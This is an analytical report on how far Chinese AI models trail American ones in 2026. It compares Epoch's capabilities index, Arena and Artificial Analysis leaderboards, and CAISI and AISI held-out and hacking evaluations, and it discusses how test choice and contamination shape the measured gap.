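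Epoch AI later gave K3 its own score, which was 157.3 in the data Epoch used on 1 September, almost two points above the preliminary estimate. K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), so the gap is still between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Interpolating between those two models now gives 4.9 months. Epoch's trend line for the frontier passed 157.3 about 5.1 months before K3 came out.

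The 90 percent range for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags of 7.3 and 3.1 months on the same trend line. The uncertainty in K3's score alone is much larger than the differences between the methods of calculating its ECI lag, and a figure like "5.27 months" is far more exact than the evidence allows.

The lag also depends on the date of the calculation, because it grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model. K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's data on 1 September, and by then the limits had risen to 5.9 and 6.8 months. A lag measured on the day of a release is at a low point, so comparing it with an average over many months will make the gap appear to be narrowing.

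### Why the two indices gave different answers

scaling01 puts the difference down to how the two indices combine tests. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test by hand and gives 58 percent to tasks for AI agents and short programming problems. It makes no allowance for how hard a test is. The ECI estimates difficulty from the results and covers more advanced mathematics, where K3 did worse. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability.

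That can't be the whole explanation, because by September the two indices placed K3 at about the same level. Artificial Analysis (2026) called it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's figures, K3 is 0.4 points below Opus 4.8 and 1.3 points below GPT-5.5, well within the margin of error.

The larger disagreement is about when American models first reached this level. Opus 4.8 set no record on the ECI when it came out in late May, because GPT-5.4 Pro had scored higher in March and GPT-5.5 Pro higher still in April. The Artificial Analysis calculation uses Opus 4.8 as the last American model below K3, so it dates the same level of capability to May or June. When several American models have nearly equal scores, the estimated lag depends heavily on which one is used for comparison. If GPT-5.5 had scored just above K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, the lag would have been at least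 2.8 months, about twice the interpolated figure.

The ECI is the better guide here because it draws on more tests and makes fewer assumptions about what each is worth. When K3 was released, it was probably four to six months behind, close to the shortest lag Epoch had recorded for China since 2023.

Moonshot's own results could not have settled the matter. It reported 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Counting wins would suggest almost no lag, since K3 won more than half its comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only a week old. But 12 of the 35 benchmarks test vision and another 12 test agents. As scaling01 points out, none tests cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long texts, and there is little serious mathematics. Counting wins also treats a half-point win the same as a 20-point win. The results do support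 the narrower conclusion that K3 was about as good at programming as the American models then available.

### Why eight points became four months

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on the ECI, and by an average of four months, so far that year. These figures don't seem to fit together, because Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months.

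The two averages come from different calculations. Epoch AI calculated the average gap in points by taking the difference between the best closed score and the best open score on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then averaging the differences. It calculated the average gap in months by finding, for each day, how long ago the best closed model had been "not significantly better" than the best open one, then averaging those times.

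The test for "significantly better" is lenient. Epoch drew many random samples from its benchmark results and refitted the index to each one. If the open model beat an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these fits, Epoch counted it as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

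The choice of test can change the lag by months, as it may for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model on 28 May. K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). By main scores, the frontier passed it on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag was 6.3 months. But K2.6's range ran from 148.4 to 159.3. If the lenient test counts it as tied with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), the frontier passed it only on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag was 3.7 months. The best closed model on 28 May was 7.8 points ahead in either case.

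The remaining difference between six months and seven arises because Epoch counts from the day a better closed model came out, which gives the shorter of the two limits in the nearest-models method.

Under Epoch's rule, a follower's lag gets shorter as its score gets less certain, so a model with few or inconsistent results will seem closer to the frontier than an equally good model with many consistent ones. The same mismatch appeared in Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison, which gave a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. Six months is the more natural estimate of how far behind the best open models probably are. Even that may be low, since Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

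By the end of the period, the lag for open-weight models also overstated the lag for Chinese models. Alibaba released a closed model, Qwen3.7-Max, on 19 May, and Epoch AI later scored it 2.6 points above the open-weight K2.6.

### What a single score hides

A model can be close to the frontier in one field and far from it in another. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore gives separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model that scores 160 overall. These scores can show where a model is relatively strong, but not which field is improving fastest, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

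*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fitted four scores per model, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. A Chinese model could therefore have a different lag on each score, and statistics alone can't determine which lag matters for transformative AI.

The gap in a single skill can be smaller or larger than the overall gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matches an American one from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity alone, it matches one from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did much worse in cybersecurity than its overall scores suggest. When Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, it got to step 17 of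 32 on average, while the most capable American models got to step 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Capability scores also don't measure how much computing a model needs to produce an answer. scaling01 thinks K3 needs more than American models for the same result, because it is very large and writes longer chains of reasoning. A country with a less efficient model can run fewer copies on the same chips, even if the model scores just as high. That would matter if AI systems were doing much of the research.

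Finally, a lag in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is, so China could stay the same number of months behind while that difference kept growing. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models and rises by 14 now, so a seven-month lag used to mean 3.5 points and now means about 8. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, that length roughly doubled with each 5-point gain. If that relationship still holds, models seven months apart differed in task length by a factor of about 1.6 at the old pace and differ by a factor of about 3 today.

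## What do public leaderboards show?

In late November 2026, American models led the two most widely quoted leaderboards, but by very different margins. The table shows Arena's rankings for 16 to 22 November, reprinted in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site ITHome, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores that Tom's Hardware reported at about the same time.

| Leaderboard | Leader | Best Chinese model |
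|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Kimi K3, 1488 (22nd) |
| Arena, web front ends | Claude Fable 5.2, 1824 | Qwen4 Max, 1751 (9th) |
| Arena, AI agents | Claude Fable 5.2, 27.4% | Qwen4 Max, 7.3% (18th) |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 |

The best Chinese score is 2.6 percent below the top score on Arena's text ranking and 28 percent below it on the Artificial Analysis index. Most of the difference between these two gaps comes from how the two organisations produce their scores.

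### Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, takes its users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers and looks for the set of ratings that best fits them all. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the chance that a user prefers A, leaving ties aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the formula behind CAISI's scale, with a second model in place of the task. Only the difference between the two ratings matters.

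Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the field, has used Arena to follow the gap between the two countries. The gaps of 103 and 23 points that Voronoi reported come from the 2025 edition, and China Daily quotes a gap of 2.7 percent from the 2026 edition. Converted into votes, the series looks like this:

| Date | Gap | Share of votes the best American model would win |
|---|---|---|
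| January 2024 | 103 points | 64% |
| February 2025 | 23 points | 53% |
| March 2026 | 2.7%, or about 40 points | 56% |
| November 2026 | 39 points | 56% |

The row for March 2026 assumes that Stanford's percentage refers to an Arena rating of around 1500. If it does, the gap was wider than a year earlier, although Stanford described it as "effectively closed". That description fits the experience of an ordinary user, who would still prefer the Chinese answer 44 times in 100. The November figure is also uncertain, because Arena gives a margin of error of 10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 for Kimi K3. Together, these put the American share of votes between 54 and 57 percent.

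Percentages of an Arena rating mean very little because the scale, like the ECI's, has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1000 from every rating, the formula would predict the same votes, but the November gap would rise from 2.6 percent to 7.4 percent. A model rated 400 points below Gemini 4 Carbon would lose ten of every eleven votes, yet its rating would be only 26 percent lower.

Arena's text ranking also does a poor job of separating the strongest models from older ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same rating, 1503, as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since followed with Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is rated a few points above its successor, K3.1 Pro. Most people probably ask questions that all these models answer well, so their votes depend heavily on tone and layout. If the ratings don't distinguish a new American model from a much older one, a narrow gap between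 an American and a Chinese model is weak evidence that the two are equally capable.

The differences are much larger when Arena's users give models tasks with many steps. On the agents ranking, users confirmed that Fable 5.2 had completed the task 22.9 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for Alibaba's Qwen4 Max.

Accounts differ on whether a Chinese model has ever led Arena. According to China Daily, Stanford found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. State of AI, an annual industry report, noted on its website in mid-2026 that Chinese models had reached the overall top five but that none had "taken and held" first place. Both can be true if the Chinese leads were short. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 was ahead of Anthropic's models on one Arena benchmark. Arena runs several rankings, and by November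 K3 was 22nd in both the text and web front-end rankings.

### Epoch's series has no Chinese leader

No Chinese model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, and Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months. The index includes many tests hard enough to separate the best models, so it is a better guide to capability than Arena's text votes.

The lag has varied around this average, from four to 14 months. When Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 25 July 2025, it reached a level of capability that OpenAI's o3 had passed 100 days earlier. The best Chinese score then hardly moved, so by 31 December the lag had grown to eight and a half months. Someone who measured the gap only once would have thought China was about to catch up or was falling behind, depending on whether they measured it in July or December.

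Tom's Hardware cites a more recent Epoch estimate that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is close to the long-run average, though GLM-5.3 may not have been China's best model at the time. Qian complains that people still describe China as catching up even though such measures keep showing it months behind. Her complaint is fair about the Epoch index, but the leaderboards that newspapers quote most often have given people better reasons to think China is catching up.

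### What the 6 percent and the 3 percent measure

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, produced two of the most quoted figures of 2026 for the gap between Chinese and American models. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. China Daily's figure of around 3 percent in October is from the same series. Bloomberg's analysts attributed the latest fall to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September.

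The figures probably come from LiveBench, because The Next Web's account of the analysis mentions that two Chinese models had entered LiveBench's global ranking. LiveBench is a collection of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and language. It regularly replaces old questions with new ones, partly drawn from recent competitions and publications, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. A program can check every answer, so the scores don't depend on human votes or grading by another model. A model's overall score is the average of its scores in each area.

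A LiveBench score has a real zero, which is getting every question wrong, so a percentage gap makes more sense here than on Arena. But what the gap means still depends on how hard the questions are. If an American model scores 60 and a Chinese model scores 3 percent lower, the Chinese model scores 58.2 and makes about 5 percent more mistakes. If the American model scores 95, the same percentage gap puts the Chinese model at 92.2, with about 57 percent more mistakes. As both countries' models approach a perfect score, the percentage gap shrinks even if the American model remains far more reliable.

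The measured gap depends heavily on the test. A few weeks after China Daily's report, an updated version of V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 45 percent below the leader's 58. The best Chinese model on that index at the time was 21 percent behind the leader. The claim that China is 3 percent behind therefore applies only to one set of questions, and converting that gap into months requires knowing when American models first reached the same score on them.

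### How Artificial Analysis calculates its index

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and takes a weighted average of the results. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes, has nine tests in four categories that each count for a quarter of the score:

- **Knowledge work:** long office projects with thousands of source files, automation of business software, and questions about long PDF documents.
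- **Coding:** changes to real open-source programs, and tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal.
- **Science:** research tasks in a terminal, and research-level physics problems.
- **General:** factual questions, with a penalty for made-up answers, and a set of 1,000 very hard questions from many fields.

The tests are mostly text and mostly in English, so the index doesn't measure any advantage Chinese models have in Chinese. A model's score also depends on how long it works on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much.

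Artificial Analysis repeatedly changed its tests and their weights in the autumn of 2026 to make the tasks harder and more realistic and to make it more difficult for developers to train for the test. In September, version 4.2 added two tests of knowledge work and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, private questions and answers rose from 20 percent of the score in version 4.1 to 40 percent in version 4.2 and 45 percent in version 4.3. They make up 60 percent of version 5.

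These revisions can change the result even when the models stay the same. TRT Haber reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 on version 4.1.1 and by 57 to 55 on version 4.2, and that the two tied at 53 on version 4.3. All three versions appeared within about a week. Fable 5.1's fall from 66 to 53 came from the revisions, so a Chinese model's score on one version isn't comparable with an American model's score on another.

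### How much of the autumn widening came from new tests?

After Kimi K3's release in July, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". K3 was then third on the index. By mid-September K3 was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro in October and recovered almost all the lost ground. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points on version 4.3.2, fourth out of 215 models and two points above GPT-6 Astra. Version 5 followed on 27 October, and the gap quadrupled overnight:

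| Date and version | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, version 4 series | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| October, version 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October, version 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| Late November, version 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The November scores must come from version 5 or a small revision of it, since K3.1 Pro scored 47, which is close to its 46 on version 5 and far from its earlier 55.

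The gap grew by 15 points in about a month. New tests account for nine of them, because the October comparison uses the same two models before and after the tests changed. The other six came from new American models, as Fable 5.2 raised the top score by seven points while Kimi's score rose by one. This split is rough because a point on version 5 isn't worth exactly the same as a point on version 4.3.

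Scores on the individual tests show where the 12-point gap on version 5 comes from. Most of them appear in the announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the FrontierCode score for Kimi is from Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Multiplying the gap on each test by the test's weight gives its contribution:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
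|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (hard questions from many fields) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real programs) | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| Five other tests | 50% | | | about 0.5 points |

Almost the whole gap comes from the first four tests, which are new or heavily revised. The American and Chinese models score nearly the same on the other half of the index, which Artificial Analysis changed much less.

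Yang attributes the widening to private questions and to the greater weight on agent tasks. Private questions can explain only part of it, because Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are both public, together contribute about seven points, while FrontierCode and CritPt, which are private, contribute less than five. Difficulty is a more obvious common feature of the four tests.

Making a benchmark harder can widen the gap between two models even if neither model changes. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. Opus 5.5 leads K3.1 Pro by 16 percentage points on the remaining 40. If both models can solve all 30 removed questions, the gap on the full 70 would be about 9 points.

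Difficulty can't explain all of the change, though. K3.1 Pro went from two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.3 to 11 points behind it on version 5, and stretching a scale can't change which model is ahead. Version 5 must put more weight on things that Astra does better, and the individual results suggest that these are scientific work and expert knowledge. Both seem more relevant to transformative AI than the long-document test that Artificial Analysis removed, especially if AI transforms society by speeding up research. The 12-point gap is therefore a better guide to who will develop transformative AI first than the earlier 3-point gap, and the sudden jump between them is not evidence that China fell behind in October.

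Fable 5.2's rise to 65 is better evidence of a widening gap, because it happened on an unchanged or nearly unchanged set of tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. In early September, Google had ranked behind both Moonshot and Z.ai on the same company's index, so two American companies had made large gains within weeks.

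With version 5, Artificial Analysis also launched the Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on a single scale. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro reached the same level on this index 93 days after an American model did. That lag is short by historical standards, but it applies to the day of K3.1 Pro's release in October. If K3.1 Pro was still China's best model when the article appeared on 4 December, the lag had grown to between four and five months. The article also says K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, which fits the October scores but leaves out Fable 5.2.

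### Where Chinese models lead

China's clearest lead is in open-weight models. When version 5 came out, the two best models with weights already available to download were DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 32 points each. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the company had promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Tom's Hardware still ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models later that month. American developers have caught up among models small enough to run on a personal computer. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scores 20, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

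A country can lead in open-weight models and still be far behind the frontier. V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both score 32 points, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest of Anthropic's current models. American companies keep their best models closed, so an open-weight ranking mostly compares the best Chinese models with second-tier American ones.

Price is a more complicated advantage. In August a Bloomberg analysis, summarised in Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026), found that American models were still more capable but that Chinese developers were increasingly winning customers because they charged less. Developers usually charge by the token, and the list prices in Arena's tables vary enormously:

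| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 |
| Qwen4 Max | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.60 |

DeepSeek charges less than a sixtieth of Anthropic's top price for each token its model writes. But China's highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index costs the same per token as Gemini 4 Carbon, which is better on most measures. American companies also sell cheap models. PYMNTS reports that Meta charges $0.10 per million tokens read for Muse Ember, less than DeepSeek charges for V4.1 Flash.

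The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the version 4.3.2 tests, while the median for similar models was 87 million. It still cost only $2.11 per task, which is 2.8 times cheaper than Opus 5.5 by the calculation in *키미 K3.1 프로* (Song, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol does better than either. On version 5, whose tasks cost more to run, it averages $1.27 per task and scores 55, nine points more than K3.1 Pro. The best value near the frontier in late October was therefore an American model. China's price advantage is mainly among models good enough for routine work.

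Much of the work people give to AI is routine, which helps explain why cheap Chinese models are so widely used. According to China Daily, V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, with about 85 trillion tokens processed in 30 days. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash was third with about 55 trillion.

Chinese models have come first or close to first most often in coding. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for coding agents in June. In October K3.1 Pro scored 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, even though it was 12 points behind on the overall index. Terminal-Bench has only 66 tasks, so each one is worth 1.5 percentage points and a small lead could be luck. On FrontierCode, V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, ahead of Google's far more expensive Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent but 18 points behind Opus 5.5.

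Eight of the top 30 models on Arena's November web design ranking were Chinese, twice as many as on its text ranking. The highest of them, Qwen4 Max, was statistically tied with OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. But it trailed Fable 5.2, another American model, by 73 points, which means users would prefer Fable's page about 60 percent of the time.

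## What do tests that the developers have not seen show?

In spring 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 7 percentage points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a well-known public programming test, and 34 points below it on a programming test that the US government keeps private. Both results come from CAISI, the government's testing centre. CAISI's other results suggest that the difference between these gaps is at most partly due to Chinese developers training their models for public tests.

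### How public tests lose their value

Developers train models on text from much of the internet, including benchmark questions that people have posted on forums, printed in papers and copied into other datasets, often with the answers. A model trained on those pages may reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out, a problem known as contamination. SWE-bench Verified, the public programming test that CAISI used, is especially exposed because its 489 problems come from 12 popular open-source projects, and anyone can look up how the projects' programmers fixed them.

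Contamination makes the gap between two models look smaller even if it affects both equally. Suppose model A can solve 80 percent of a test's questions and model B can solve 60 percent, and both have memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. A will score 84 percent and B 68 percent, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16.

Scores can also rise without any leak. Developers who know what a test looks like can write thousands of similar practice tasks and reward the model for solving them. They can also try many versions of a model and release the one that scores best. With 20 equally good versions and a 100-question test, luck alone can add several points to the best score. Some of the training builds real skill, but the score usually rises more than the model's ability on tasks that look different.

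A held-out test prevents most of this because its questions aren't public, but the protection is rarely complete. CAISI uses a "semi-private" set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and a few outside organisations may have had access to them. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to someone else's servers. CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so those companies could in principle have kept a copy. It downloaded DeepSeek V4's weights and ran the model itself, so DeepSeek never received the private questions.

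### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, and committed to the list before it had any results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and gave every model the same tools and computing limits for multi-step tasks. To check that it was running V4 properly, it repeated GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions for which DeepSeek had already reported a score. CAISI's result was 90 percent, and DeepSeek's was 90.1, according to IBTimes Australia's *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*

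| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real programs) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
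| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Three school mathematics contests | Yes | 96–100% | 92–95% | 90–93% | 96–97% |
| **Overall score** | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI used the item response formula to combine the results and found that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

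DeepSeek said in its own report on V4 that the model was three to six months behind the frontier, but the benchmarks in that report suggest a smaller gap. CAISI calculates that on those tests V4 is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. IBTimes Australia points out that newer American models were available for comparison.

Most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from the choice of fields. V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 or slightly better in mathematics and science, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. Because CAISI weighted the five fields equally and used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning, those two tests and PortBench carried about half the weight in V4's overall score. Someone who cares mainly about answering science questions could reasonably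 put V4 much closer to the frontier than CAISI did.

### Are the private questions the reason?

GPT-5.5 did almost equally well on SWE-bench, which is public, and PortBench, which is private, while V4 fell from 74 percent to 44. Contamination could cause a fall like that, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, also fell, from 73 percent to 41. If memorised answers or special training raised V4's public score, they must have raised GPT-5.4 mini's by about as much.

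A simpler explanation is that SWE-bench no longer separates recent models well. The three American models in the table differ by up to 8 points on SWE-bench and up to 37 on PortBench. Similar SWE-bench scores are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, wherever they were made. American models can also rank differently on the two tests. In a later round of CAISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench but lost to it by 17 on PortBench.

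V4's largest deficit was on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points. The test has 285 puzzles taken from a training platform for hackers. CAISI estimated V4's score from a sample of the puzzles, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had shown the same pattern the year before. When CAISI tested it in November 2025, it scored 93.1 percent on one set of mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8, and was 3 points behind on GPQA. On Cybench, an older set of hacking problems, it scored 40 percent to GPT-5's 73.5. Chinese models have come close to American ones on questions with short answers but have been much weaker at some tasks that take many steps. The type of task seems to affect the gap at least as much as whether the questions are secret.

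Contamination is still possible in mathematics. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three contests, although Opus is much stronger overall, and the problems date from 2024 and 2025, before V4 came out. But V4 may just be good at mathematics, and its 5-point lead on one of the contests amounts to only one or two extra answers, because that contest has 30 problems.

The best models now get nearly everything right in school contests, so those contests can't show how good each model is. FrontierMath would be a better check because its problems are much harder and mostly unpublished, but there are few results for Chinese models. Kimi K3 scored lower on it than the older GPT-5.2 Pro, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because OpenAI paid for the original problems and had access to most of them.

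### GLM-5.2 and the shrinking lag

Less than two months after V4, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be six months behind the American frontier. CAISI's results don't support Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability falls between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6, and was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench.

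The individual scores show less progress than the narrowing of the gap from eight months to six suggests. Both Chinese models took eight of the same tests. GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher than V4 on the hacking puzzles, and the two were within about 2 points of each other on the other seven tests. On PortBench, the only private test of general ability in the GLM-5.2 assessment, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4.

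CAISI also reported no ARC-AGI-2 result for GLM-5.2. Abstract reasoning had been one of V4's weakest fields and had counted for a fifth of its score, so leaving it out may have made GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier. Small changes also matter near the top of the scale, where an increase from 97.1 to 98.6 percent on a mathematics contest roughly doubles a model's odds of success but could easily be luck on 30 problems. The choice of tests and chance therefore probably explain part of the two-month improvement.

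### Hacking, where governments have tested most

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately measured the gap in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

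The two ends of the new range come from different kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. The second is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

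DeepSeek's V4 did worse than the headline range suggests. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even at release. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may get stuck for lack of planning ability as well as hacking skill. But the ability to sustain a long project matters a great deal for transformative AI, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

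AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. They were also far cheaper to use. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4 cost $0.28. The price advantage depends on which American model is used for comparison. When CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the test.

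Neither institute's July figure for GLM-5.2 covers the most important recent advance. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that the narrower gap didn't show whether open-weight models would soon make similar jumps.

On 17 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the new Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena. Six days later, the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind its American rivals in hacking. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a public test in which models turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*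 (Shen, 2026). They gained full control of the software in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never did.

The institutes didn't name those American models, so the averages can't show how many months behind K3 was. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives a rough minimum, since it lists scores of 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview on the same test. Both models date from April, so K3 was at least about three months behind at writing attacks. The institutes also estimated K3's overall hacking ability, but the margin of error is wide because they used only this one test.

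K3 was still a clear improvement on GLM-5.2. On average, it got six steps further through the simulated attack, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that the model was at least four and probably six months behind in general ability, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. That estimate agrees with K3's lag on the Epoch index, so the hacking results probably make the model look weaker than it is overall.

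Hacking scores may become a worse guide to general ability. Moonshot says it removed hacking material from the training of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, because it didn't want to publish weights that advanced the frontier in hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. If they are right, a poor hacking result for K3.1 Pro would partly reflect what Moonshot left out of its training.

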